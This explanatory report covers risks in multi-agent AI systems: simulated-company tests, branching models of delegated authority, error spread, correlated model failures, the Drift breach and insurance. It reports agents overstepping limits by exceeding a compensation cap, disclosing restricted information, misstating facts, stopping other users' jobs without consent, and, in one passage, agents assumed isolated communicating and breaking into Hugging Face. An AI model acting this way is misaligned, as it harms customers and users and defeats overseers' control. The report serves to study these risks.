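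When Ma and colleagues removed the pressure of an approaching quarter-end, wrong emails fell from 9 to 5 in 30 runs, partly because the number of runs with no email rose from 9 to 17. With a rule that made agents ask the approver, the approver became involved in 29 of 30 runs, yet seven customers still received a wrong email. The approver's answer arrived after other agents had written their summaries, and nothing ensured that those agents corrected them.

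### Differences between models

The table shows how many runs of each model failed in the three tests. A dash means that Ma and colleagues reported no results for the model on that test.

| Model | Broke the compensation cap (of 6) | Disclosed restricted information (of 9) | Misstated the discount's status (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
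| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 8 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | – | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 1 | 5 |

Every model failed at least once in every test it took, and no model was the safest in all of them. Grok 4.3 had the fewest wrong emails but disclosed restricted information in all nine delegation runs. A model that a company chose for its good result in one test could therefore do badly in another.

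The figures for single models are rough because each comes from so few runs. A model that broke the cap in two of six runs could plausibly have a true rate between about 10 and 70 per cent. A model that broke it in all six could still have a true rate as low as about 61 per cent. The combined rate for the compensation test is more precise, with a 95 per cent interval from 66 to 87 per cent, but it applies only to this mix of models in this simulated company.

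### Why agents fail to check

Tomašev and colleagues suggested an explanation some months before these experiments appeared. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on human organisations, where it means the range of instructions that someone who accepts an authority will carry out without thinking critically. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone in current AI systems. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a wide zone lets a slight misunderstanding or a context-dependent harm pass down the whole chain.

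A $15 credit and a question about a project's budget both fall well inside such a zone. Each looks harmless by itself and becomes a problem only because of its context. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to have "dynamic cognitive friction". An agent would recognise when a request that seems safe is ambiguous enough in context that it should ask the delegator about it or have a person check it.

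The EAIR experiments fit this conceptual argument but were not designed to test it. The compensation results also have simpler explanations: checking took time, paying improved the agents' scores, and few agents had looked up the policy. Researchers could help separate these causes by putting the $40 cap in every agent's instructions. If breaches then became rare, ignorance of the rule was probably the main cause, whereas incentives or indifference would be more likely if breaches remained common.

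Another EAIR test shows that the source of a claim can affect how carefully an agent checks it. Reviewer agents received the same false claim that an outside supplier had caused a service outage. When the claim came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, the reviewer publicly blamed the supplier in 20 per cent of runs, compared with 1.7 per cent when it came from an intern. Reviewers opened none of the incident records in 42 of the 480 runs and reached the wrong conclusion in all 42, compared with 18.5 per cent of the other runs.

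### When nobody takes responsibility

An agent may also notice a problem and leave it to others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have long studied it among bystanders to emergencies. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for it at two stages in the study of coding teams that built a sepsis program. At the first stage, the agents may not discover the harm because each works on one part and never runs the complete program. At the second, an agent may discover the harm but say that someone else should fix it, argue that it needs no fixing, or say nothing.

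The average gap between single agents and teams was 24 percentage points. It fell to 18 points when Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, to 17 when they also accounted for whether any agent had noticed the harm, and to 4 when they added attempts to fix the problem. The failure to act therefore seems to have mattered more than the failure to notice, much as the agents in the compensation test often had the total but did not act on it.

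The stages are hard to separate completely, because an agent must notice a harm before it can try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues only observed these behaviours, which they labelled using another Claude model, so their analysis cannot prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

In the news-recommender task, the agents had to write a program to pick 50 articles from a collection in which the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. Teams scored 12 to 17 points lower than single agents with four of the five models. Teams using the fifth, Mythos Preview, scored only 3 points lower, although that model had by far the largest gap in the sepsis task. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

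Letting agents talk to each other did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, a group chat raised the teams' average score by about 12 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. The effect ranged from a gain of 54 points with Mythos Preview to a loss of 3 points with Claude Opus 4.6.

A written safety specification from the manager agent raised the average by 15 points. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification led the agents to design their own parts more cautiously, because it did not make them more likely to test the program or notice harm. When the manager also made one coding agent responsible for the whole program's safety, the gain rose to 32 points.

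Companies may still prefer teams of agents because they can get better results. In earlier experiments with a simulated consultancy and a software team, Anthropic found that teams produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

### Agents that serve different people

The agents in these experiments all worked for one organisation, but personal AI agents act for different users, just as London underwriters each acted for a different group of investors. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when agents acting for different users share a resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. In every scenario, they compared a single agent that received all the users' requests (a coordinator) with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

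In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget for running jobs on an AI model. They wanted more than the budget allowed, so the agents had to decide which jobs mattered most. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value. Teams that could not send messages achieved 7 per cent, and the coordinator achieved 64 per cent.

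Many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16. Teams also lost value by using tokens on jobs they did not finish.

The budget test measured how well the agents used a shared limit, not whether they exceeded it. It still supports the worry about hidden totals, because a sensible choice for one user could leave too little of the budget for a more important job. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size.

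A good group result can also hide harm to individual users. Paliskara and colleagues found that GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent about four to seven times per run. The software allowed every agent to do this, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it.

In a second setting, agents for urgent patients competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic. An agent had to move a routine appointment, book the urgent patient in time and find the displaced patient a new slot. When the information about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 85 per cent. Here too, having the information did not ensure that an agent acted on it. The agent handling the booking had all the relevant facts for 57 per cent of the patients whom the teams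 failed.

Paliskara and colleagues tested clearer instructions, which told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. These raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the 84.3 per cent that the coordinator achieved without them. Separate agents can therefore do well with suitable procedures, at least in a setting whose problems the designers already understand.

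Sometimes the information arrived too late. In a third setting, personal assistants arranged a shared food order or booking, and one user made a special request. In at least 94 per cent of runs, someone had sent this request to the agent that completed the order, but the message was in that agent's context at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent.

Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a block that prevented checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the block. The agents would have seemed well informed from a complete record of their messages, although many had acted before reading them.

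### From simulated companies to real ones

None of these studies measured how often permitted actions add up to a breach in working businesses. The EAIR rates depend on how the simulation was set up, including choices such as a customer who seeks money from every agent and a cap that no software enforces. A company whose payment system already adds up each customer's compensation might have almost no such breaches. They might be more common than in the simulation if a company divides the work among more agents, or among several suppliers with separate records.

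The compensation test also never had one agent handle all five tickets, so it cannot show how much of the overspending came from dividing the work. A single agent under the same incentives might also have ignored the handbook. Srinivasan and colleagues and Paliskara and colleagues compared teams with single agents on other tasks, and the teams usually did worse.

A company could measure its own rate fairly easily by grouping a past quarter's payments by customer and counting the totals that exceeded the cap even though each payment was within its agent's limit. This requires only the payment ledger, the agents' limits and the policy. For customers who received money from both the shop and the payments company, the two firms would first have to combine their ledgers.

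## How does the chance of harm grow as authority is passed on?

The five agents in the compensation test could together pay one customer no more than $100 without breaking their own limits, because there were only five of them. That maximum no longer holds when an agent can authorise other agents, because the number of agents is not fixed. If those agents can authorise more in turn, the number able to cause harm depends on how many agents each one authorises and how many times authority is passed on.

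Wang models this growth as a branching process, a kind of mathematics that Victorian scholars developed to work out whether family names would die out. An agent with authority creates m candidate branches on average. The candidates start in a sandbox, and each later receives authority with probability s. One agent therefore passes authority to R = ms branches on average. Each agent with authority also has a probability p of causing the harm in question, such as deleting a live database. (The letters p, r and R have different meanings here from those in the reinsurance formulas.)

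R counts only the branches that can do harm, so it can stay low even when a system searches widely. If each agent creates three candidates and one in six receives authority, R is 0.5. If half receive authority, R is 1.5.

### One equation with three outcomes

Let h be the probability that no agent anywhere in the tree causes harm. The first agent must do no harm, which has probability 1 − p, and the same must be true of the whole tree below each branch it authorises. Each of those smaller trees grows by the same rules as the original, so each is harmless with probability h. If the first agent authorises K branches, they are all harmless with probability hᴷ. Writing ψ(h) for the average of hᴷ over the possible values of K gives

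h = (1 − p)ψ(h).

The answer is the largest solution between 0 and 1. If K follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of independent events, then ψ(h) = e^(R(h − 1)).

When p is small, the chance of at least one harmful act, H = 1 − h, takes one of three forms:

- If R is below one, H ≈ p/(1 − R).
- If R is exactly one, H ≈ √(2p/β), where β is the average of K(K − 1). For Poisson numbers, β = 1.
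- If R is above one, H approaches 1 − ξ as p approaches zero, where ξ is the probability that the tree eventually stops growing.

The table applies the Poisson version to two levels of reliability.

| R | Average number of agents with authority | H if p is 1 in 10,000 | H if p is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 | no finite average | 1.4% | 0.14% |
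| 1.5 | no finite average | 58% | 58% |

When R is below one, authority tends to die out after a few generations. On average, the tree contains two agents with authority when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9, so the chance of harm is about 2p or 10p. Making each agent 100 times safer lowers the chance of harm from the whole tree by the same factor.

At R = 1, every tree still stops growing eventually, and in 37 per cent of cases the first agent authorises nobody. But a few trees grow to thousands of agents before they stop, and these account for most of the risk. Making each agent 100 times safer now makes the tree only ten times safer.

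When R is above one, some trees never stop growing. At an R of 1.5, about 42 per cent die out, and the other 58 per cent grow to contain an unlimited number of agents, so even a very unlikely failure eventually happens in them. Improving the agents hardly helps, and only a lower R can reduce the risk. If each agent has three candidates and p is 1 in 10,000, reducing the share that receives authority from 50 to 30 per cent cuts the chance of harm from 58 to 0.1 per cent.

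H is the chance that any harm occurs, regardless of how much. Suppose one agent in ten authorises ten branches and the rest authorise none. R is still one, but β is 9, and the chance of harm falls from 1.4 to about 0.5 per cent. Authority is concentrated in fewer, larger trees, each of which could contain several harmful acts.

### Why R can exceed one when circulating claims cannot grow

While R is below one, the average number of agents with authority, including the first, is

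1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

Stanard and Wacek's total for the spiral contains the same series, with 1 − w in place of R. Here w is the leakage factor, and 1 − w is the share of claims that stays in circulation in each round. The series adds up to 10 if R is 0.9 (w is 10 per cent), and to 100 if R is 0.99 (w is 1 per cent).

The similarity is closest for averages. At R = 0.99 and p = 1 in 10,000, a tree contains 100p harmful acts on average, but the chance that it contains at least one is only about 73p. The chance is lower than the average because a few very large trees contain several harmful acts each.

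A firm can pass on at most the whole of a claim, so the share that stays in circulation cannot exceed one. Because agents can copy permissions, the average number of agents to which each agent passes its authority (R) can exceed one. If R is 1.5, the tenth generation contains about 58 agents on average, each with as much authority as the first agent.

An organisation that misjudges R can be wrong about the total harm, especially when R is close to one, whereas a mistake about w left the reinsurers' total net loss unchanged. If the organisation believes R is 0.9 when it is actually 1.1, the chance of harm in the Poisson version is about 18 per cent instead of the 0.1 per cent it would expect.

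### When the average risk is the wrong one

These calculations assume that p is known. In practice, an organisation might estimate it by testing many branches and then certify that a branch causes harm with probability r on average. Wang shows how such a certificate can be accurate but misleading.

Suppose half of the candidate branches have no risk and the other half have a risk of 2r. The average risk is r, as certified. But the parent agent doesn't choose branches at random. If it can tell the two groups apart and gives authority only to the riskier group, every branch it authorises has a risk of 2r.

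A parent could easily do this without intending harm. Suppose a coding agent sends out ten branches to investigate a fault. Five conclude that a customer chose the wrong setting, and they need no special permission. The other five propose changing the live database. The parent requests authority only for those five, which are also the ones that could do damage.

The error can grow if selection happens at several levels. If one branch in eight carries all the risk, its risk is 8r, eight times the average, and three rounds of choosing the riskier half would single it out. Selection can also reduce risk if the parent discards the branches that look dangerous. The average alone is not enough to tell which of these is happening.

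Doubling p doubles the chance of harm when R is well below one and raises it by about 41 per cent when R is one. When R is above one, doubling p makes little difference because the risk is already high.

Insurers call a similar problem adverse selection, in which the customers who most want cover may be the most likely to claim. In the personal accident spiral, too, the first reinsurers knew more about the business than some firms further along the chain.

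Wang's remedy is to require a certificate that holds for the particular branch, given everything the system knew when it approved the request:

P(harm from activation i | history before activation i) ≤ aᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the certified limit, and the history includes the tree so far, the test results and whatever led the parent to choose this branch. Wang's proposed risk budget depends on this condition. But Wang does not show how to obtain such certificates, and notes that a score from a trained monitor would not be enough by itself. The monitor would need to be tested on the branches that parents actually choose, under the same selection rules.

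### What the model assumes

Wang describes the three-case model as a diagnostic tool rather than a literal picture of working agents. Its evidence consists of proofs and computer calculations on synthetic data. In one set of calculations, with p at 0.5 per cent, the chance of harm was 1.23 per cent at R = 0.6, 9.68 per cent at R = 1 and 51.86 per cent at R = 1.4. At R = 1.4, the chance was still about 51 per cent when p was reduced to 0.001 per cent. These results confirm that the formulas behave as the theory predicts, but the work did not involve running any language models.

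In the model, agents fail independently, and each decision to grant authority is independent of the others. In practice, branches may share an AI model or a tool and fail together. Decisions may also affect one another. A supervisor who sees the tree growing might become stricter, while one facing a deadline might approve requests more readily.

It also assumes that all agents with authority are alike. If a planning agent authorises five workers that cannot authorise anyone else, the planner's average is well above one, but the tree ends after one step. Wang's more general model handles this by giving each type of agent its own averages. The tree then stays limited as long as the spectral radius of the table of averages is below one. Klages-Mundt and Minca used the same quantity for reinsurance payments.

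Unlimited depth is the least realistic assumption, and it matters most when R is above one. Let H₀ = p be the chance of harm from the first agent alone. For Poisson numbers, Wang's method gives the chance of harm with L further generations as

H_L = 1 − (1 − p)e^(−R·H_(L−1)).

With R at 1.5 and p at 1 in 10,000, the chance of harm is 0.08 per cent for three further generations, 1.7 per cent for ten and 39 per cent for twenty. A tight depth limit therefore removes most of the danger in this example. Making each agent safer also helps again, because the limit stops the tree from growing forever.

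Some agent software limits the depth of delegation. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that OpenAI's Codex CLI disables the tools for starting and managing sub-agents at a maximum depth. The system in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a default depth limit of three. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, stops sub-agents from starting their own by default. But *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the code of eleven such systems, found that users can lift this restriction for a particular agent, after which no numerical limit on depth applies.

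A depth limit does less when every agent starts many others. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, each sub-agent has the same tools as its parent and can start more in the same way. If those tools can cause the harm in question, s is 1 and R equals m. If each agent starts five others, a total of 156 agents have authority after three further generations, and the chance of harm is about 1.5 per cent when p is 1 in 10,000.

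### How many sub-agents do real systems create?

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the sub-agents that three commercial coding agents created across 354 programming tasks. The average was 6.69 for easy tasks, 7.53 for medium ones and 15.84 for hard ones. In the benchmark with the longest projects, Claude Code created an average of 133.69 on the hardest tasks.

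These are totals for a whole task, so they do not give m, the average number of sub-agents created by one agent. Dividing the number of sub-agents by the number of agents would not give m either. That ratio is below one in any finished tree, because every agent except the first has exactly one parent. In the tree of 156 agents, it is 155/156, although every agent that could start others started five. To estimate m or R correctly, an organisation would have to leave out the agents that the depth limit prevented from delegating.

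Li and colleagues did not measure s, but their results show that sub-agents often had enough authority to damage each other's work. They identified 804 coordination failures in 1,062 runs. Of these, 213 involved conflicting or unprotected writes to shared files, including 120 overwrites of material the agents were meant to deliver. The damage was limited to test projects. An agent that can write to a shared folder has authority in Wang's sense if the harm being considered is the loss of the files in it.

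### How mistakes spread in teams of agents

No published experiment appears to have measured R for authority. Several have measured how a mistaken claim spreads between agents, but that is a different process because an agent can repeat an error without having permission to act on it. The two processes can combine when an agent with authority relies on a false claim.

The closest match to R = ms comes from Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. They connected six copies of Grok 4.3, gave one of them a false claim and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. They repeated this on 36 tasks with each agent linked to two, four or five others. The adoption rate, which corresponds to s, was about a third in every arrangement, so the average number of new adopters rose with the number of links, which corresponds to m, from 0.667 to 1.333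 and then 1.667.

The product crosses one between two and four links, but the error did not take over the network. In the 12 tasks that Niu and colleagues followed to the end, the share of the other five agents that adopted it averaged 20 per cent with two links and 33 per cent with four or five. A network of six soon runs out of new agents to persuade. The averages also don't show whether the agents decided independently, because they would look much the same if the model always accepted a third of the false claims and always rejected the rest.

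In simulations of 32 agents, Niu and colleagues found a gradual change around the threshold. When their equivalent of R rose from 0.64 to 1.20, the share of runs in which the error reached at least seven agents rose from 4.6 to 19.6 per cent. They also showed that extra links do not raise their equivalent of R if each sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its neighbours. Similarly, if agents had to divide a permission rather than copy it, the total would not grow with the number of branches.

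Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found much faster spread. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions and ran teams built with six popular software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. Their model predicts that the number of agents relying on an error will grow at first when βρ > δ, where β is the chance that one agent passes the error to another in a given round, δ is the chance that an agent drops it, and ρ is the spectral radius of the network. (This β is unrelated to Wang's.) The fitted values of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, while δ was never above 0.025, so agents almost never corrected the error once they had accepted it.

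This design made the error unusually hard to reject, because agents generally treat their instructions as reliable. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it usually did not affect the final result. How far an error spread also depended on where it began. In two frameworks where a supervisor directs several workers, an error that began with the supervisor reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker reached 15.9 per cent of them in one framework and 9.7 per cent in the other.

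*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast. The study tested three Qwen models in six kinds of workflow, mostly on questions that require facts from several documents. A factual error in the material given to all the agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points, so the teams absorbed most local mistakes.

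Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the spread of errors from measurements of individual agents. Their model adds up the effects along paths of one hand-over, two hand-overs and so on. This series resembles the spiral's, but it ends after a fixed number of terms because each workflow has a limited number of steps. The predictions put the experimental conditions in roughly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.47 for direct statistical predictions that ignored the workflow's structure. An organisation might therefore be able to estimate how errors will spread before it connects its agents, at least for workflows like those in the tests.

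Errors can also shrink as work passes along a chain. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains in which each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or incorrect claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, or about 20 per cent at each hand-over. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed some correct information too. These agents had an advantage over those in the discount test by Ma and colleagues, where later agents could not see the original transcript.

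The largest reported growth factors come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, in which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. They report that errors grew 17.2 times when agents worked separately and nobody checked the combined result, but only 4.4 times with a central coordinator. These factors estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused. Teams got tasks wrong only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did. The growth factor also did not help predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

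The experiments probably disagree in part because the later agents differed in what they could see and how much they trusted it. Early mistakes seem especially hard to recover from. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

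*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs to their causes and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its first visible symptom. In the most common pattern, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and the team then acted on it. A request checked only at the last step may therefore look reasonable, because the mistake behind it happened several steps earlier.

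## What happens when many chains depend on the same model or provider?

Agents in different chains, and even different companies, may use the same AI model, tool, data source or login, and a fault in that shared component can make them all fail together. The branching model doesn't account for this because it assumes that agents fail independently.

Wang shows how a shared defect changes the calculation. Let g be the chance that such a defect exists and causes harm, and let H be the chance that a chain causes harm for any other reason. The total chance of harm is

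g + (1 − g)H.

Suppose H is 0.0002, roughly the chance of harm in a tree where R is 0.5 and each agent fails once in 10,000 times. If g is 0.001, the total chance of harm is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0002, or about 0.0012. The shared defect accounts for five-sixths of that total. Making every agent 100 times safer in other respects would reduce H to 0.000002, but the total would still be about 0.001.

The formula describes a single chain. When many chains share a defect, their losses also happen together, like those from the reworded refund policy in the shop example.

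*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that backups, detection and reversible actions control only the faults that stay within one agent, and that only structural prevention can lower the risk from a shared model. The second claim may be too strong. If a defect causes harm over several hours, a provider that detects it in the first few chains could withdraw the model before the rest fail.

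*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes agents that behave alike because they have similar models and training data from critical functions that depend on a few cloud and model providers. A firm that adds a second model may avoid some of the first one's errors, but an outage will still stop both if they run on the same cloud. If the online shop's service agent and the payments company's billing agent use the same model, they may misread a complaint in the same way, even if the shop regards the billing agent as an independent check.

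### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from different developers reduces the shared risk only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random choice would have produced 13 and 33 per cent.

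Models shared more errors when they came from the same developer. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and designs differed, so the problem may persist as models improve. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A firm that bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and might not have discovered this without testing them together.

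Models give the same wrong answers partly because some questions have one especially tempting wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

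Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Any number of further judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But a separate task, in which the models chose the better of two responses, gave a similar figure of 2.0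 votes.

Even accurate measurements of how often pairs of models fail together may not determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are wrong together a quarter of the time, as independent models would be. All three could be wrong together anywhere from never to a quarter of the time.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That is 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 3 to 8 per cent, and any mistakes in the answer key would make correct answers look like joint failures. However, Chen also found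 more joint failures than expected on programming tasks, which were graded by running the code.

For two models that check claims, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10 per cent, a correlation of 0.36 raises the share that both accept from 1 per cent to 4.2 per cent, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 3.3 per cent.

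Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, which are averages for pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. They tested 15 openly available models by applying simple classifiers to each model's internal activity. Choosing a different family did not reliably reduce shared errors. Moving from same-family to different-family pairs lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one type of classifier, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so a firm would usually gain more from a more accurate checker than from one of a different family.

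A firm can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose a test in which two models separately judge a claim and its opposite, such as "12 is less than 20" and "12 is more than 20". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But the test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. In the experiments, it caught anywhere from 5 to 78 per cent of shared errors.

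Choosing models carefully can help a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how much a compression program could shorten their answers when it processed them together, since shared patterns make text easier to compress. Under majority voting, groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not help in this way once the compression measure was held constant.

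All these studies tested answers to questions or judgements of text, not actions. They give good reason to doubt that different models will fail independently, but they cannot show how often several chains would take the same harmful action.

### Many reports from one source

Agents can also agree because they relied on the same evidence. If the shop asks three agents whether a customer is committing fraud, and all three read the same mistaken note in the customer's file, their agreement may look like confirmation from three sources. Reid and colleagues warn of a similar false consensus among agents that share a base model.

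Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured how misleading it can be to treat reports from a shared source as independent. A small language model read memos about 300 fictional companies and estimated each one's revenue. The model sometimes made mistakes, and the figures in a memo could differ from the true revenue. Bara combined up to 32 reports on a single memo as if they were independent, and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95 per cent of the time. The range contained it 94 per cent of the time with one report, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32.

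The range narrowed with each report, but the estimate hardly improved. On revenues averaging about 500, the typical error of the combined estimate fell from about 96 to 87, while 32 independent reports would have reduced it to about 17. The model also tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread the same memo, with a correlation of about 0.72 between the errors.

The range was more reliable when the reports drew on more sources. It contained the true revenue 93 per cent of the time when Bara used 16 reports on 16 separate memos, compared with 40 per cent for 16 reports on one memo. The experiment used only one model and invented documents, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

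A reader may not be able to tell from the reports how many sources they came from. Bara tested a program that grouped reports with similar wording and counted each group as one source. Rewording the reasoning raised the program's average count by 1.4, while quadrupling the true number of sources raised it by only 0.04.

Checking the evidence again may not correct the mistake either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents reading a shared feed of information accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the group decided by majority vote or by asking a judge with access to the original material. The study suggests recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent has added. Without such records, a firm may count one piece of evidence many times, just as gross claims in the spiral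 counted the same losses repeatedly.

### One integration with access to hundreds of firms

A shared login can expose many firms even if no model makes a mistake. Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, connected to its customers' other systems, including their Salesforce databases of sales contacts. Customers authorised these connections with OAuth tokens, which are stored credentials that let one program use another without a password.

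According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), attackers gained access to Salesloft's code repository between March and June 2025. In August they reached Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' tokens, which they used from 8 to 18 August to search those customers' data. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reported that the attackers looked especially for keys to other cloud services, so one stolen token could have given them access to those services too.

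Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Its investigators first described an attack through Drift's connection to Salesforce. Two days later, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) added in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that other connections were also affected and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

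Each customer could see the access it had given Drift, but its own records would not have shown that hundreds of other firms had done the same. This concentration made Drift a much more valuable target than any one customer's connection. The Cloud Security Alliance says ordinary monitoring missed the theft because the activity came from a trusted integration that the customers had approved.

The breach is strong evidence that delegated access can accumulate at one supplier, but it is not evidence of correlated AI errors. People stole the tokens, and the same thing could have happened to a supplier of ordinary software.

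Organisations can also be wrong about which agents are separate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR later found that agents assumed to be isolated had been communicating with each other. Tieman and Markou note that few of the agents involved refused to take part, and warn that near-identical agents can all fail together.

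### How insurers treat shared AI risk

It may be unclear which insurance policy would pay for a breach like Drift's. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an event could be at once a cyber incident, a failure of an AI agent and a loss that a general liability policy excludes.

In a comparison of 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, 53 per cent of the combinations where public material indicated a position were covered, 20 per cent were excluded and the rest were unclear. These figures probably overstate the cover available, because they come largely from marketing and public filings rather than signed contracts.

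Insurers call the unclear cases silent exposure. A policy written without AI in mind may neither include nor exclude an agent's mistake, so an insurer can take on AI risk without counting it. Insurers began to rewrite their policies to deal with this. From 1 January 2026, American insurers could add Verisk's standard exclusion for generative AI to their general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion. Leung and colleagues also found insurers narrowing the wording of standard cyber policies in 2026, while Coalition and AXA XL had already added explicit AI cover to theirs. An exclusion clarifies the insurer's exposure but leaves the policyholder to bear the loss.

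Losses that hit many policyholders at once are harder for insurers to handle. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one firm. He said they could not easily price a provider's mistake that created "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many firms.

The earlier figures show why. Suppose an insurer promises £1 million to each of 1,000 firms and puts each firm's annual chance of a claim at 0.0012. Claims would average £1.2 million a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer will almost never pay more than £9 million in a year. With the shared defect, it faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying £1 billion. Leung and colleagues argue that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the largest shared loss. None of the products they examined covered the accumulation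 of losses from one provider's failure.

Aon earns money by arranging insurance and reinsurance, and Munich Re, Coalition and the specialist Armilla sell AI insurance, so all four have a reason to emphasise the risks. However, Kalinich's warning concerns a loss that their products do not fully cover. Leung and colleagues state that they have no financial interest in the insurers they discuss.

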